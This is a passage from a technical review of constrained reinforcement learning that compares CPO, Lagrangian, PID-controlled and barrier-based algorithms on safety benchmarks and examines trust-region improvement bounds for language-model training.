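| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO failed to fully satisfy the limit in nearly all of the environments. The last column matters most for safety during training because it counts every unsafe step the agent took while learning. CPO also did much worse than the Lagrangian methods by that measure. Ray and colleagues attribute this to CPO's approximation errors and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the earlier tasks. They note that the Lagrangian methods enforced the limits fairly reliably despite their own approximation errors, and that this contradicts the 2017 result.

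The averages hide large differences between robots. CPO's violation was 0.353 for the point and 0.361 for the car, but 1.065 for Doggo, so on average it exceeded Doggo's limit by more than unconstrained PPO did. TRPO-Lagrangian reduced Doggo's violation to 0.019, but its return was only 0.054, and a robot that hardly attempts the task can easily stay safe. With the point, however, TRPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 0.565 with a violation of 0.014, so inactivity does not explain its whole advantage.

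Joshua Achiam was first author of the CPO paper and joint first author of the benchmark, so a misunderstanding of the algorithm or a bias against it is unlikely to explain the poor result.

The tuning is a more serious concern, because the researchers did it by hand for each class of algorithm and warned that the results might not show any of them at its best. Small differences in implementation had large effects on TRPO and PPO, so a better CPO implementation might well narrow the gap, though it would have to do so a great deal to change the ranking on safety.

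The benchmark also left out the failure predictor that provided the safety margin in 2017. Including it would probably have reduced CPO's violations, so the experiment understates how well the complete 2017 method works. The experiment is still a fair test of the update that Proposition 2 describes, which has no predictor. The Lagrangian methods had no predictor either.

The amount of data may also have contributed. In 2017, each Point-Circle update used 50,000 steps in episodes of 50 to 65 steps, or at least 769 episodes. A Safety Gym update for the point robot used 30,000 steps in 30 episodes. An average over 30 episodes is a much rougher estimate of expected cost, and the random layouts make episodes vary more. No experiment has isolated this effect, and the Lagrangian methods worked with batches of the same size.

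### Later results for and against CPO

In *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022) compared their new method with CPO on five tasks, using ten seeds. CPO exceeded the limit on the Goal and Button tasks, which resemble those in Safety Gym, but Liu and colleagues report no such failure on a version of the 2017 Circle task. They think approximation error during the update probably caused the failures. The Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO satisfied the constraints better than CPO.

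Their own method has a worst-case bound of the same form as Proposition 2. With a KL limit of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows the cost to exceed its limit by up to 1,500 times the largest expected cost advantage, slightly more than CPO's bound allows. Yet the method met the cost target in more than three quarters of the results late in training. The bounds evidently don't reliably predict which of the two algorithms will stay within its limit.

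Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, found a similar difference between tasks, using three seeds and a cost limit of 25. After training, CPO's average cost was 13.2 on a Circle task and 42.6 on a Goal task. TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 27.1 on the Goal task, close to the limit, but 74.7 on the Circle task, where it also earned less reward than CPO. The ranking from Safety Gym therefore doesn't hold everywhere. CPO may do better on Circle because the boundary never moves, which could make it easier to predict how a small change in the policy will affect the cost.

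CPO also did well in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar, 2023), where a simulated hand with 24 joints had to pick up a ball and carry it to a target. The hand incurred a cost whenever it left a narrow cylinder around the straight path to the ball. CPO had fewer violations than TRPO for all three cylinder widths, both during training and in 500 trials afterwards. TRPO had more violations even when the cost was subtracted from its reward. CPO kept to the cost limit for most of training, and all the trained policies completed the task at least 95% of the time.

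These conditions favoured CPO because the policies had first learned to imitate 25 human demonstrations. An agent that has already roughly learned to reach the ball needs to explore less, and its first policy is more likely to be near the limit. Jain and colleagues did not test a Lagrangian method, so their results show that CPO is safer than TRPO but not that it is the best choice.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) set the cost limit to zero in *GUARD*, a benchmark with more kinds of robot. In the Goal tasks, the robot had to avoid eight hazards. The table gives the average cost per episode at the end of training, with the return in brackets, over two seeds.

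| Robot | TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 7.5 (26.2) | 3.2 (25.9) | 2.5 (25.5) |
| Two-legged walker | 9.8 (56.7) | 8.0 (51.9) | 3.4 (33.8) |
| Arm with three joints | 23.9 (19.9) | 22.1 (16.3) | 2.1 (6.1) |

CPO cut the point robot's cost by more than half with almost no loss of return, but with the arm it was barely safer than TRPO. Zhao and colleagues conclude that CPO and a related method tend to keep returns high but are less safe, especially on robots with many joints, while Lagrangian methods are safer but earn lower returns. Ray and colleagues found the same trade-off with Doggo. None of the three algorithms reached the zero limit with any of these robots.

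### What a limit on expected cost leaves out

Even a policy that satisfies the constraint exactly can behave dangerously. An average of 25 unsafe steps per episode may mean 25 in every episode, or 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. CPO's costs on Eckel and colleagues' Goal task were uneven. The average cost was 42.6, and the average over the worst half of the episodes was 85.2, exactly twice as much, so the other half must have had no unsafe steps.

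The order of the unsafe steps can matter too. A robot that briefly touches the edge of a forbidden area eight times has the same cost as one that stays inside for eight steps in a row. Eckel and colleagues argue that the long stay is usually more harmful and that the agent learns less from it about where the boundary lies. They propose expected maximum consecutive cost steps, which measures the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode as a fraction of the episode's length, then averages the highest fraction from each batch of episodes over training. They calculated it separately for each third of training, using only the worst tenth of the batches.

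On the Circle task where CPO ended well under its limit, this measure was 0.57 in the first third of training, so in the worst batches some episode had an unbroken unsafe run that lasted more than half its length. By the last third, it had fallen to 0.29. On another task, CPO and WCSAC had the same average cost per step over training, 0.11, but in the last third the measure was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC. It probably understates CPO's advantage, because CPO's batches contained ten episodes and WCSAC's only one, and a maximum over ten episodes tends to be higher.

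The score is useful alongside the total cost but can't replace it, because a low score does not prove that an agent is safe. On three of Eckel and colleagues' tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian had some of the lowest scores late in training because it took the shortest route straight through the forbidden area. It ended with a cost of about 9, above the limit of 5.

An average over episodes can also hide situations with no safe way out. A car too close to an obstacle to brake in time has not yet incurred any cost. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, object that an expected-cost limit does not directly show whether the current action is leading to such a state. CPO's cost estimates include later costs, but several good starting positions can still offset a bad one in the average. Hao and colleagues train a network to estimate a risk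 that is zero only where the policy will never violate a constraint, at least if the policy and the environment are deterministic. They prove that their update both lowers this risk and raises the return, but the proof assumes exact gradients, which a program that learns from samples does not have.

Ray and colleagues mention that designers can use other limits within the same framework, such as limits on the probability of a high total cost, the average cost of the worst episodes, or the expected cost in each state. Each limit still covers only what the designer counts as a cost. In the easier Goal environments of Safety Gym, for example, the robot can knock over a vase without incurring a cost. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that constraints may only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They reply that a program can learn costs from people,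 just as it can learn rewards, and that a rule such as not hitting anyone should carry over to new tasks more easily than a reward for assembling a particular product.

There is also a limit to how safe this kind of training can be. CPO learns what is dangerous from the unsafe steps in its latest batch, then discards the batch after the update. Ray and colleagues point out that algorithms without a memory of past experience must keep having unsafe encounters to learn from them. If a CPO agent reached the zero limit in GUARD, its next batch would contain no unsafe steps to show which actions to avoid.

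## Lagrangian methods and later constrained algorithms

In the 2019 Safety Gym comparison, Lagrangian methods stayed much closer to the cost limit than CPO, although their theory guarantees less. CPO's theory bounds the violation after every update, while the theory for Lagrangian methods covers only the policy that training eventually reaches. Later algorithms are meant to extend that guarantee to every earlier policy in training.

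### How the penalty weight overshoots

A Lagrangian method trains the policy to maximize its return minus ν times its expected cost. After each batch, the program compares the measured cost with the limit d and adjusts the penalty weight:

ν ← max(0, ν + η(J_C(π) − d))

Here η sets how fast the weight changes. Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode and η is 0.1. In each update, pursuing reward adds 10 unsafe steps per episode and the penalty removes 10ν, so the number stays level when ν is 1. The agent has just learned to run faster and now takes 35 unsafe steps per episode.

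| Update | Measured cost | New weight | Change in cost | Next cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 2 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 15 |

The first update brings the cost to the limit, but the weight is still twice what it should be, because it starts to fall only when the cost is below the limit. The cost therefore drops to 15, and the agent gives up reward to be safer than the limit requires. Over the next three updates, the weight falls to 0 and returns to 1, the cost climbs back to 35, and the cycle repeats. The six costs in a cycle average exactly 25, but two of the six policies exceed the limit by 10.

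Such violations are compatible with the theory. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) cites proofs that, under certain assumptions, Lagrangian methods converge to the best policy within the limit. The proofs require the penalty weight to change more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

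### The zero duality gap

It isn't obvious that a single penalty weight can stand in for a constraint at all. For any weight ν, let D(ν) be the highest value that any policy achieves of

J(π) − ν(J_C(π) − d).

A policy within the limit has a penalized return at least as high as its actual return, so D(ν) is never below the best safe return. The dual problem is to find the weight that minimizes D(ν), and the duality gap is the difference between this minimum and the best safe return. If the gap is positive, the penalized problem gives a value higher than any safe policy can achieve.

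Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. This is surprising because the return is not a concave function of the policy. The proof describes each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. For any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, there is a third policy with those frequencies, and its return and cost are the same weighted averages of theirs. The problem is therefore linear in the frequencies.

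The result equates two values but does not make each policy safe. Suppose a robot can work fast, for a return of 10 and a cost of 50, or slowly, for a return of 5 and no cost. With a cost limit of 25, it does best by mixing the two equally, for a return of 7.5. When the weight on cost is ν = 0.1, working fast scores 10 − 0.1 × 25 = 7.5 and working slowly scores 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 7.5, so the gap is zero. But at any lower weight the robot always works fast, and at any higher weight it always works slowly. Even though the result holds, a program that finds the best policy for each weight can alternate between costs of 50 and 0.

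A network can't represent every policy, which adds an error term. If it can match any policy to within ε in every state, where ε is twice the total variation, the minimum of the dual problem falls short of the best safe return by at most

(B₀ + ν*B)·ε/(1 − γ).

B₀ and B bound the reward and cost per step, and ν* is the best weight for a slightly stricter limit. With both bounds and ν* equal to 1, γ = 0.99, and a total variation of 0.01, the error is at most 4, out of a possible return of 100. This bound is informative, but ε is rarely so small. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most policy networks output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. Such a network cannot represent a policy that passes an obstacle on the left or the right with equal probability but never drives straight at it. Its best approximation is to pick one side, which makes ε about 1 and the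 error term about 200.

Their convergence theorem also assumes that a reinforcement learning program can get within a fixed distance of the best policy for every weight, so each change of weight requires a complete training run. With the same numbers, a cost limit of 25 and a starting weight of 0, under the theorem it could take up to about 3,900 such runs to bring the dual value within 2 of its target, plus the training error. Practical programs instead change the weight after every batch. In Paternain and colleagues' grid world, where the agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability, the gap vanished when they computed the best policy exactly. With a single gradient step per weight, the gap shrank more slowly and only came close to zero. Merging grid cells, which makes the policy coarser, widened the gap, and the agent with the coarsest policy never learned the task.

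The theorem also assumes that the environment's transition probabilities are fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the agent has to prepare for the worst case within a range of probabilities. The gap is then positive and returns to zero only when the range shrinks to a point.

### Why the weaker guarantee can have the better record

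CPO relies on a prediction, whereas a Lagrangian method relies on a running total of measurements. Suppose every update adds two more unsafe steps than the program predicts. CPO measures a cost of 27, plans a cut of 2 and ends up at 27 again. It computes its weight on cost afresh for each batch, so it never corrects for its low predictions. A Lagrangian weight keeps rising as long as the measured cost stays above the limit of 25, until the extra penalty cancels the error. In the worked example, the balancing weight would rise from 1 to 1.2, and the average cost would still be 25.

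This correction works without a bound on the error, whether the error comes from the network, the sampling or the shift in state visits. It would explain the Safety Gym result. However, it works only for errors that persist over many updates, and only after violations have occurred.

### PID control of the weight

Stooke and colleagues recognized the usual weight update as integral control, a standard engineering technique in which the correction is the sum of past errors. On a Safety Gym task in which the four-legged Doggo presses buttons, they found that the cost and the weight both oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle out of step with each other. Engineers expect this pattern from a badly tuned integral controller.

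Stooke and colleagues added the other two parts of a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller. The proportional part responds to the current violation, and the derivative part to how fast the cost is changing. In the worked example, adding 0.05 times the current violation to the weight changes the next six costs from 25, 15, 15, 25, 35 and 35 to about 20, 18, 24, 28, 27 and 25. The oscillation dies out instead of repeating. On the Doggo task, PID control damped the oscillations and greatly reduced the violations. Stooke and colleagues also reported the best results on Safety Gym at the time.

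Other researchers did not always find this improvement. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and ordinary TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. During training on a task where a car drives to goals, the average cost per episode was 13.7 with PID control, 16.7 with TRPO-Lagrangian, 16.8 with CPO and 19.9 with no constraint. The worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID control and at least 64 with TRPO-Lagrangian. The paper's method, which adds the remaining cost budget to the state the agent observes, averaged 0.2. At least 99% of its episodes had no cost, so those that did must have averaged more than 20.

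### A trust region that contains only safe policies

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, returned to the goal of safety at every update. Their algorithm, C-TRPO, adds a barrier term to the KL divergence that TRPO uses to measure the distance between policies. This term grows to infinity as the new policy's expected cost approaches the limit, so a trust region of any finite size contains only safe policies. If the first policy is safe and each update finds the exact best policy in the region, no later policy violates the limit.

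The exact C-TRPO update does not need the tiny steps that CPO's guaranteed update needs, because its barrier term uses the new policy's true expected cost. That cost is unknown until the agent has run the policy. CPO's theory is meant to bound it from old data, while the exact C-TRPO update is defined as if it were already known. The careless delivery robot has a true cost of 0.405 and a limit of 0.09, so the exact trust region excludes its policy. The practical program has only the predicted cost of 0.045, which is within the limit.

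Milosevic and colleagues also prove that, with infinitely small steps, the policy stays safe throughout training and approaches the best safe policy. The theorem assumes exact gradients, finitely many states and actions, and a parameterization that can represent every policy. For the practical update, they prove only a bound on the constraint violation, of the same form as CPO's. This bound is somewhat tighter because the barrier takes up part of the trust region, but it approaches CPO's vacuous bound as the barrier gets weaker. The abstract describes C-TRPO as "guaranteeing constraint satisfaction throughout training", which is true of the exact update but not of the one they ran, so C-TRPO fails the first test of survival.

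C-TRPO's practical program becomes more cautious near the cost limit. With a KL limit of 0.01 and the recommended barrier strength, its quadratic approximation lets the predicted cost rise by at most 0.32 when the cost is 5 below the cost limit, and by at most 0.045 when it is 0.1 below. CPO may use up the whole margin in one update. If C-TRPO exceeds the cost limit anyway, it takes recovery steps like CPO's until the cost is below 80% of the limit.

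Milosevic and colleagues measured violations during training by cost regret, the sum of the amounts by which the expected cost exceeded the limit at each update. Updates within the limit counted as zero. They used eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25, five seeds and 10 million steps. In the first four tasks, the robot incurs a cost for moving too fast. P3O is a version of PPO with a fixed penalty for exceeding the limit.

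| Task | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID control | C-TRPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,324 | 2,774 | 1,768 | 1,417 | 244 | 11 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,142 | 2,547 | 3,340 | 2,094 | 105 | 228 |
| Hopper | 3,568 | 6,076 | 5,910 | 3,650 | 1,056 | 14 |
| Humanoid | 117 | 1,110 | 1,299 | 914 | 186 | 0 |
| Point, goals | 2,532 | 4,095 | 5,136 | 2,234 | 2,460 | 1,215 |
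| Point, pushing | 2,701 | 2,828 | 3,465 | 1,981 | 2,626 | 832 |
| Car, buttons | 6,067 | 10,343 | 22,554 | 3,256 | 6,300 | 12,134 |
| Racing car, circle | 2,247 | 4,890 | 6,322 | 2,574 | 1,466 | 1,368 |

C-TRPO violated the limit in every task. If each update used 20,000 steps, its regret of 2,460 on the point robot's goal task would mean that it exceeded the limit by about five unsafe steps per episode, averaged over all of training. The totals combine violations from before the agent first became safe, which the theorem does not cover, with later ones.

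C-TRPO had less regret than CPO in six tasks. The reduction was large for the ant, the half-cheetah and the hopper, but only about 3% in the point robot's tasks. Part of the improvement came from the 80% rule for recovery. An ablation suggests that the barrier also helped, since C-TRPO without the rule still had less regret than CPO with it.

P3O, which has no guarantee of safety during training, had the least regret in six of the eight tasks. In the speed-limited tasks, it earned about as much reward as C-TRPO. In two of the others, it stayed safer largely by doing less. Its return was 5.7 compared with C-TRPO's 20.9 on the point robot's goal task, and 0.9 compared with 30.3 on the racing car's goal task.

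Both ordinary Lagrangian methods had more regret than CPO in all eight tasks, the opposite of the Safety Gym ranking. The choice of measure partly explains the reversal, because Ray and colleagues averaged all costs over training, so updates below the limit could offset updates above it. The worked example would average exactly the limit of 25 but have a regret of 20 per cycle. CPO also ended much closer to the limit than it had in 2019, with a final cost of at most 33.5, so the tasks or the implementation must matter too. PID control had less regret than PPO-Lagrangian in every task, which supports Stooke and colleagues' argument about oscillation.

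### Central path PPO

C-TRPO inherits TRPO's costly update, so Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, developed a version for PPO. The central path is the series of best policies that results from gradually weakening a barrier around the limit. It approaches the best safe policy from the inside. Their algorithm, C3PO, tries to stay near this path by adding to PPO's loss a penalty of

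κ · max(0, predicted rise in cost − min(m, wm)),

where m is the remaining margin. In the experiments, κ was 30 and w was 0.05, so an update could use 5% of the margin without a penalty. At a cost of 15 and a limit of 25, the predicted cost may rise by 0.5. At a cost of 30, the penalty applies until the predicted cost has fallen by 5.

The exactness theorem shows that a large enough κ gives the same solutions as a hard constraint on the barrier term. Another result shows that a suitable w makes the simpler penalty above equivalent, as long as the predicted cost does not fall. Both results compare exact solutions over all policies, but the neural version follows gradients of a clipped estimate and replaces the KL limit with PPO's clipping, which does not bound the KL divergence. Even an exact solution would limit only the predicted cost, so these theorems do not guarantee safety.

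Milosevic and colleagues distinguish safe exploration, which requires every policy during training to be safe, from safe convergence, which requires only the final policy to be safe. They claim "strict feasibility during training" for C3PO, but their experiments support the paper's later, weaker claim that it stayed within the cost limit for most training iterations. The evidence is a set of learning curves, some of them hand-picked. The results table covers only the end of training, when C3PO was under the limit of 25 in six of eight tasks but had a cost of 37.9 on the point robot's goal task and 53.4 on the car's button task.

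### Counting violations and recovery times

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) measures how often training violates the limit and how long each violation lasts. Its algorithm is a Lagrangian method with an extra penalty that takes effect as soon as the cost exceeds the limit, before the weight has built up. The algorithm divides this penalty by the squared length of the cost gradient, so the correction is gentler and less likely to overshoot where a small change in the network alters the cost a lot.

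The extra penalty provably leaves the solutions of the constrained problem unchanged, and a small enough step provably reduces any violation above a certain size. Neither result guarantees that the policies stay within the limit during training.

Violation frequency is the fraction of epochs, or rounds of data collection and training, in which the average cost exceeds the limit. Time to safety is the average number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit. The next table gives the number of violations, followed by the time to safety. The counts must include every epoch spent over the limit, not just the start of each violation, because otherwise multiplying them by the recovery times would often give more epochs than the whole run had. Augmented PPO adds a quadratic penalty to a Lagrangian method. FOCOPS and CUP are related methods that approximate the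 constrained update with ordinary gradients.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID control | Augmented PPO | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals | 66 / 3.1 | 112 / 7.1 | 144 / 6.5 | 116 / 4.1 | 215 / 21.5 | 98 / 9.3 |
| Point, buttons | 104 / 3.7 | 83 / 5.1 | 125 / 5.0 | 145 / 5.2 | 130 / 9.5 | 126 / 12.2 |
| Car, goals | 117 / 4.2 | 141 / 7.2 | 148 / 6.1 | 135 / 4.4 | 201 / 39.5 | 118 / 9.9 |
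| Car, buttons | 116 / 4.5 | 214 / 11.8 | 108 / 12.3 | 142 / 5.0 | 210 / 11.4 | 161 / 10.4 |
| Ant | 123 / 5.2 | 122 / 14.0 | 135 / 8.9 | 139 / 4.6 | 150 / 24.0 | 125 / 21.4 |
| Humanoid | 101 / 4.9 | 140 / 9.7 | 124 / 6.5 | 135 / 4.2 | 79 / 8.1 | 36 / 6.3 |
| Half-cheetah | 40 / 8.2 | 110 / 26.3 | 118 / 9.3 | 84 / 3.2 | 117 / 35.7 | 90 / 30.5 |
| Hopper | 13 / 2.3 | 83 / 20.7 | 114 / 9.5 | 129 / 3.0 | 111 / 14.1 | 91 / 23.7 |
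| Swimmer | 20 / 4.4 | 28 / 8.7 | 116 / 12.8 | 25 / 5.2 | 50 / 77.5 | 94 / 38.5 |

CSPO recovered fastest in six of the nine tasks and had the fewest violations in five, but it still typically exceeded the limit in about 100 epochs on the button tasks, the ant and the humanoid. Belouadah and colleagues exclude the first 30% of training (150 of 500 epochs). If the counts cover only the remaining 350, CSPO was over the limit in about a third of them on the car's tasks. An agent has learned least about what is dangerous during the excluded period, so these figures can't establish that CSPO explores safely. The comparison also omits CPO and C-TRPO. FOCOPS's result on the swimmer is hard to interpret, because an average recovery of 77.5 epochs does not fit into 50 epochs of violation unless the two figures cover different periods.

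PID control recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian in seven tasks but also had more violations in seven. This can happen because a controller that holds the cost very close to 25 will often be slightly above it, and violation frequency counts an average cost of 25.1 the same as one of 50. Cost regret accounts for the size of each violation, but the same total can come from a short, large violation or a long, slight one.

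### Final costs in matching experiments

Belouadah and colleagues ran all their algorithms in OmniSafe, a shared library of safe reinforcement learning methods. Their experiments use the same number of steps and seeds and the same cost limit as those in *Embedding Safety into RL*, so the two papers' final costs can be checked against each other. In the next table, the 2024 figures come from the C-TRPO paper and describe the end of training. The 2026 figures come from the CSPO paper and cover the last 100 epochs. Returns are in brackets.

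| Algorithm | Point, goals (2024) | Point, goals (2026) | Car, buttons (2024) | Car, buttons (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 28.2 (20.4) | 26.9 (22.6) | 33.5 (1.1) | 33.3 (0.9) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 22.5 (9.4) | 22.0 (21.8) | 39.2 (0.3) | 25.8 (0.5) |
| PPO with PID control | 21.8 (6.1) | 25.1 (6.4) | 23.8 (−1.2) | 32.7 (−1.4) |
| C-TRPO | 29.6 (20.9) | 24.8 (19.3) | 36.8 (1.0) | 34.8 (0.7) |

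CPO's results agree well between the two papers, and in both, CPO and C-TRPO end far above the limit on the car's button task. However, on the point robot's goal task, PPO-Lagrangian earned more than twice as much return in the 2026 experiment as in the other paper's, at almost the same cost. A new algorithm that beats one version of this baseline might not beat the other. C-TRPO's final cost on the goal task was 29.6 in its original paper, 23.3 in the C3PO paper and 24.8 in the CSPO paper, so whether it ends within the limit depends on the experiment.

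On the nine tasks in the 2026 comparison, CSPO always ended within the limit, C-TRPO exceeded it on three, and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on four. Most of PPO-Lagrangian's violations were less than 2 above the limit, while C-TRPO's ranged from 3 to 10.

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) addresses the same oscillation in algorithms that reuse stored experience. An ordinary penalty weight falls once the policy is safe, and optimizing for reward can then push the cost back over the limit. *SGPC* adds a second weight that never falls, which pulls the policy towards nearby actions with a lower predicted cost whenever the program finds any. These actions guide only the training, and the agent still carries out the actions its own policy chooses.

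The main results for SGPC do not include a count of violations during training. The learning curves show the costs of test runs, and the tables score only the finished policies, over 500 episodes per method. With a cost limit of 25, one version of SGPC had an average cost below 15 in all eight tasks. On the point robot's goal task, its average was 12.6, with a standard deviation of 16.7. If every result had been within the limit, the standard deviation could not have been more than 12.5, so some results must have exceeded the limit even after training.

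## Trust region bounds in language-model training

Developers often train language models with PPO or similar algorithms, and researchers have tried to extend TRPO's improvement guarantee to this setting. Long answers make this difficult because TRPO's penalty grows with the square of the task's length, and a language model may take thousands of steps before it receives any reward.

### Tokens as actions

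A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The token is the action, the prompt and the text so far are the state, and the model is the policy. The reward often comes once, at the end. In mathematics training, for example, a checker may give the finished answer 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

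Training usually doesn't discount rewards, so γ = 1. This makes TRPO's bound undefined because the bound divides by (1 − γ)², as Qi, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Bounds for language models use T, the number of tokens in an answer, instead of 1/(1 − γ).

Most of the experiments below compare new methods with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of PPO that needs no value network. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO also penalizes the sound steps in a wrong answer.

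### Different probabilities from the same weights

Large training systems use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients. Even with identical weights, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same text because they add numbers in different orders and sometimes at different precision. Computers round after each operation, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

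The differences can be large in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a token with a probability of 0.9 in one program and about 0.001 in the other. The weights also differ when the trainer makes several updates from one batch or the generator is still using an older copy.

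This mismatch can make PPO's clipping ineffective, because clipping does not limit the gradient when a bad action has become more likely. If the generator gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.9, the probability ratio is 900. If the answer is wrong, the trainer multiplies that token's gradient by 900, even though no update made the token more likely.

Qi and colleagues tested how much the mismatch matters by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should approach perfect accuracy. Methods without a trust region collapsed even at very low learning rates, and the mismatch grew as they collapsed. The researchers' own method was stable when it measured divergence from the generator's probabilities, but collapsed when it used probabilities the trainer had recomputed. This fits the theory, in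 which the old policy is always the one that produced the data.

At most 0.5% of all updates caused the damage. These updates had lowered a token's probability by at least 0.5 in an answer with a negative advantage, and blocking them was enough to prevent the damage.

### The classical error bound

The surrogate objective L(π′) predicts the change in expected reward from text that the old policy π wrote. Its error is

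J(π′) − J(π) − L(π′).

Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' token probabilities in any context, and δ the largest KL divergence. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so advantages are at most 1 in absolute value, and the new policy's average advantage in any context is at most 2ε. The model makes t − 1 choices before token t, so the two policies' distributions over the text so far differ by at most (t − 1)ε in total variation.

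The surrogate's error comes only from averaging these advantages over the old policy's text instead of the new policy's. Two averages of the same quantity differ by at most twice its largest size times the total variation, so the error at token t is at most

2 × 2ε × (t − 1)ε = 4(t − 1)ε².

Summing this over all T tokens gives 2T(T − 1)ε². By Pinsker's inequality, ε² ≤ δ/2, so the total error is at most T(T − 1)δ.

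Li and colleagues calculate the bound for an answer of 4,096 tokens and a maximum KL divergence of 0.0001. It is 4,096 × 4,095 × 0.0001, or about 1,677, which is vacuous because the maximum reward is 1.

### Tighter bounds that still exceed the reward

Much of the looseness comes from using (t − 1)ε to estimate the total variation. This estimate reaches about 29 at the last token, although total variation can never exceed 1. Li and colleagues derive several better estimates, including the coupling bound, which caps the total variation at 1. Their Pinsker-marginal bound relies on KL divergences adding up along a text. The first t − 1 tokens contribute at most (t − 1)δ, so the total variation is at most √((t − 1)δ/2), which is 0.45 at the last token.

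The mixed bound uses D, the expected total KL divergence over the whole answer. If D is 0.01, the total variation is at most √(0.01/2), or about 0.07, at every position. The error bound is 2T√(δD).

The table gives the results for 4,096 tokens. The third column uses only the two KL divergences, δ = 0.0001 and D = 0.01. The last column also assumes direct total variation measurements of 0.005 for the worst token and 0.05 for the whole answer.

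| Bound | Growth with answer length | From KL divergence | With total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 | 839 |
| Coupling | T for long answers | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Pinsker-marginal | T^1.5 | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Mixed | T | 8.2 | 4.1 |

An adaptive bound uses the average divergence at each position. It is at least as tight as the Pinsker-marginal bound, and tighter when a few positions account for most of the divergence.

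Li and colleagues describe these as the first non-vacuous improvement guarantees for long answers, but even 8.2 and 4.1 exceed the maximum reward of 1, and the surrogate would have to predict a gain of more than 4.1 to certify an improvement. The mixed bound also assumes that most tokens hardly diverge. If every token diverged by the maximum of 0.0001, D would be 0.41 and the mixed bound would be 52.

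The KL version of the mixed bound is below 1 only if δD is less than 1/(2 × 4,096)², or about 0.000000015. If D stays at 0.01, the worst token's KL divergence must be below 0.0000015, about 1/67 of its value in the example.

Even that would rarely certify an improvement. If D is 0.01, the probabilities of answers change so little that the expected reward can rise or fall by at most 0.07. An accurate surrogate can't predict a larger gain, so the error bound must also be below 0.07. In general this requires δ < 1/(8T²), or about 0.000000007 for 4,096 tokens. The 0.07 limit on the possible loss is more informative than anything in the table.

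### Masking whole answers

All of Li and colleagues' bounds require a limit on either the largest divergence in any context or a total that covers every context. They prove that limiting the average KL divergence, as TRPO does, cannot limit the maximum. If a context with a KL divergence of 1 occurs once in a million answers and every other context has a divergence of zero, the expected total per answer is one millionth, although the maximum is 1.

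The trust region masking algorithm checks every token position in every sampled answer. The generator stores its probabilities, so the trainer can compute the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary rather than estimate it from the chosen token. If the divergence exceeds the threshold anywhere in an answer, the algorithm drops the whole answer from the gradient. Dropped answers still count in the batch size, so they make the update smaller.

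Li and colleagues argue that dropping only the offending tokens would not restore the guarantee, because this changes the loss but leaves the two policies as far apart as before. They are right, but the same is true of dropping whole answers.

Long answers also have more chances to exceed the limit. If each token has a 0.01% chance of exceeding it, about 90% of 1,000-token answers stay within it, but only 37% of 10,000-token answers do. This could discourage long reasoning, so Li and colleagues also propose versions that average over the answer's length.

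### From the sampled contexts to all contexts

The algorithm checks only the contexts in its batch, but the theorem takes a maximum over every context the model could reach. If 500 sampled answers all pass, one can be 95% confident that at most about 0.6% of answers would fail, but the theorem requires that none would. The check also comes before the gradient step, so it does not cover the policy that the step produces.

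Li and colleagues acknowledge the first gap. Their theorem separately assumes that the limit holds in all reachable contexts. They note that the mask never removes anything if this assumption holds, and that the error bound is invalid if it fails. In that case, even a very low rejection rate does not make the masked objective close to the original one. Masking can therefore expose a violation of the assumption and protect the gradient from extreme ratios, but it can't make the theorem apply.

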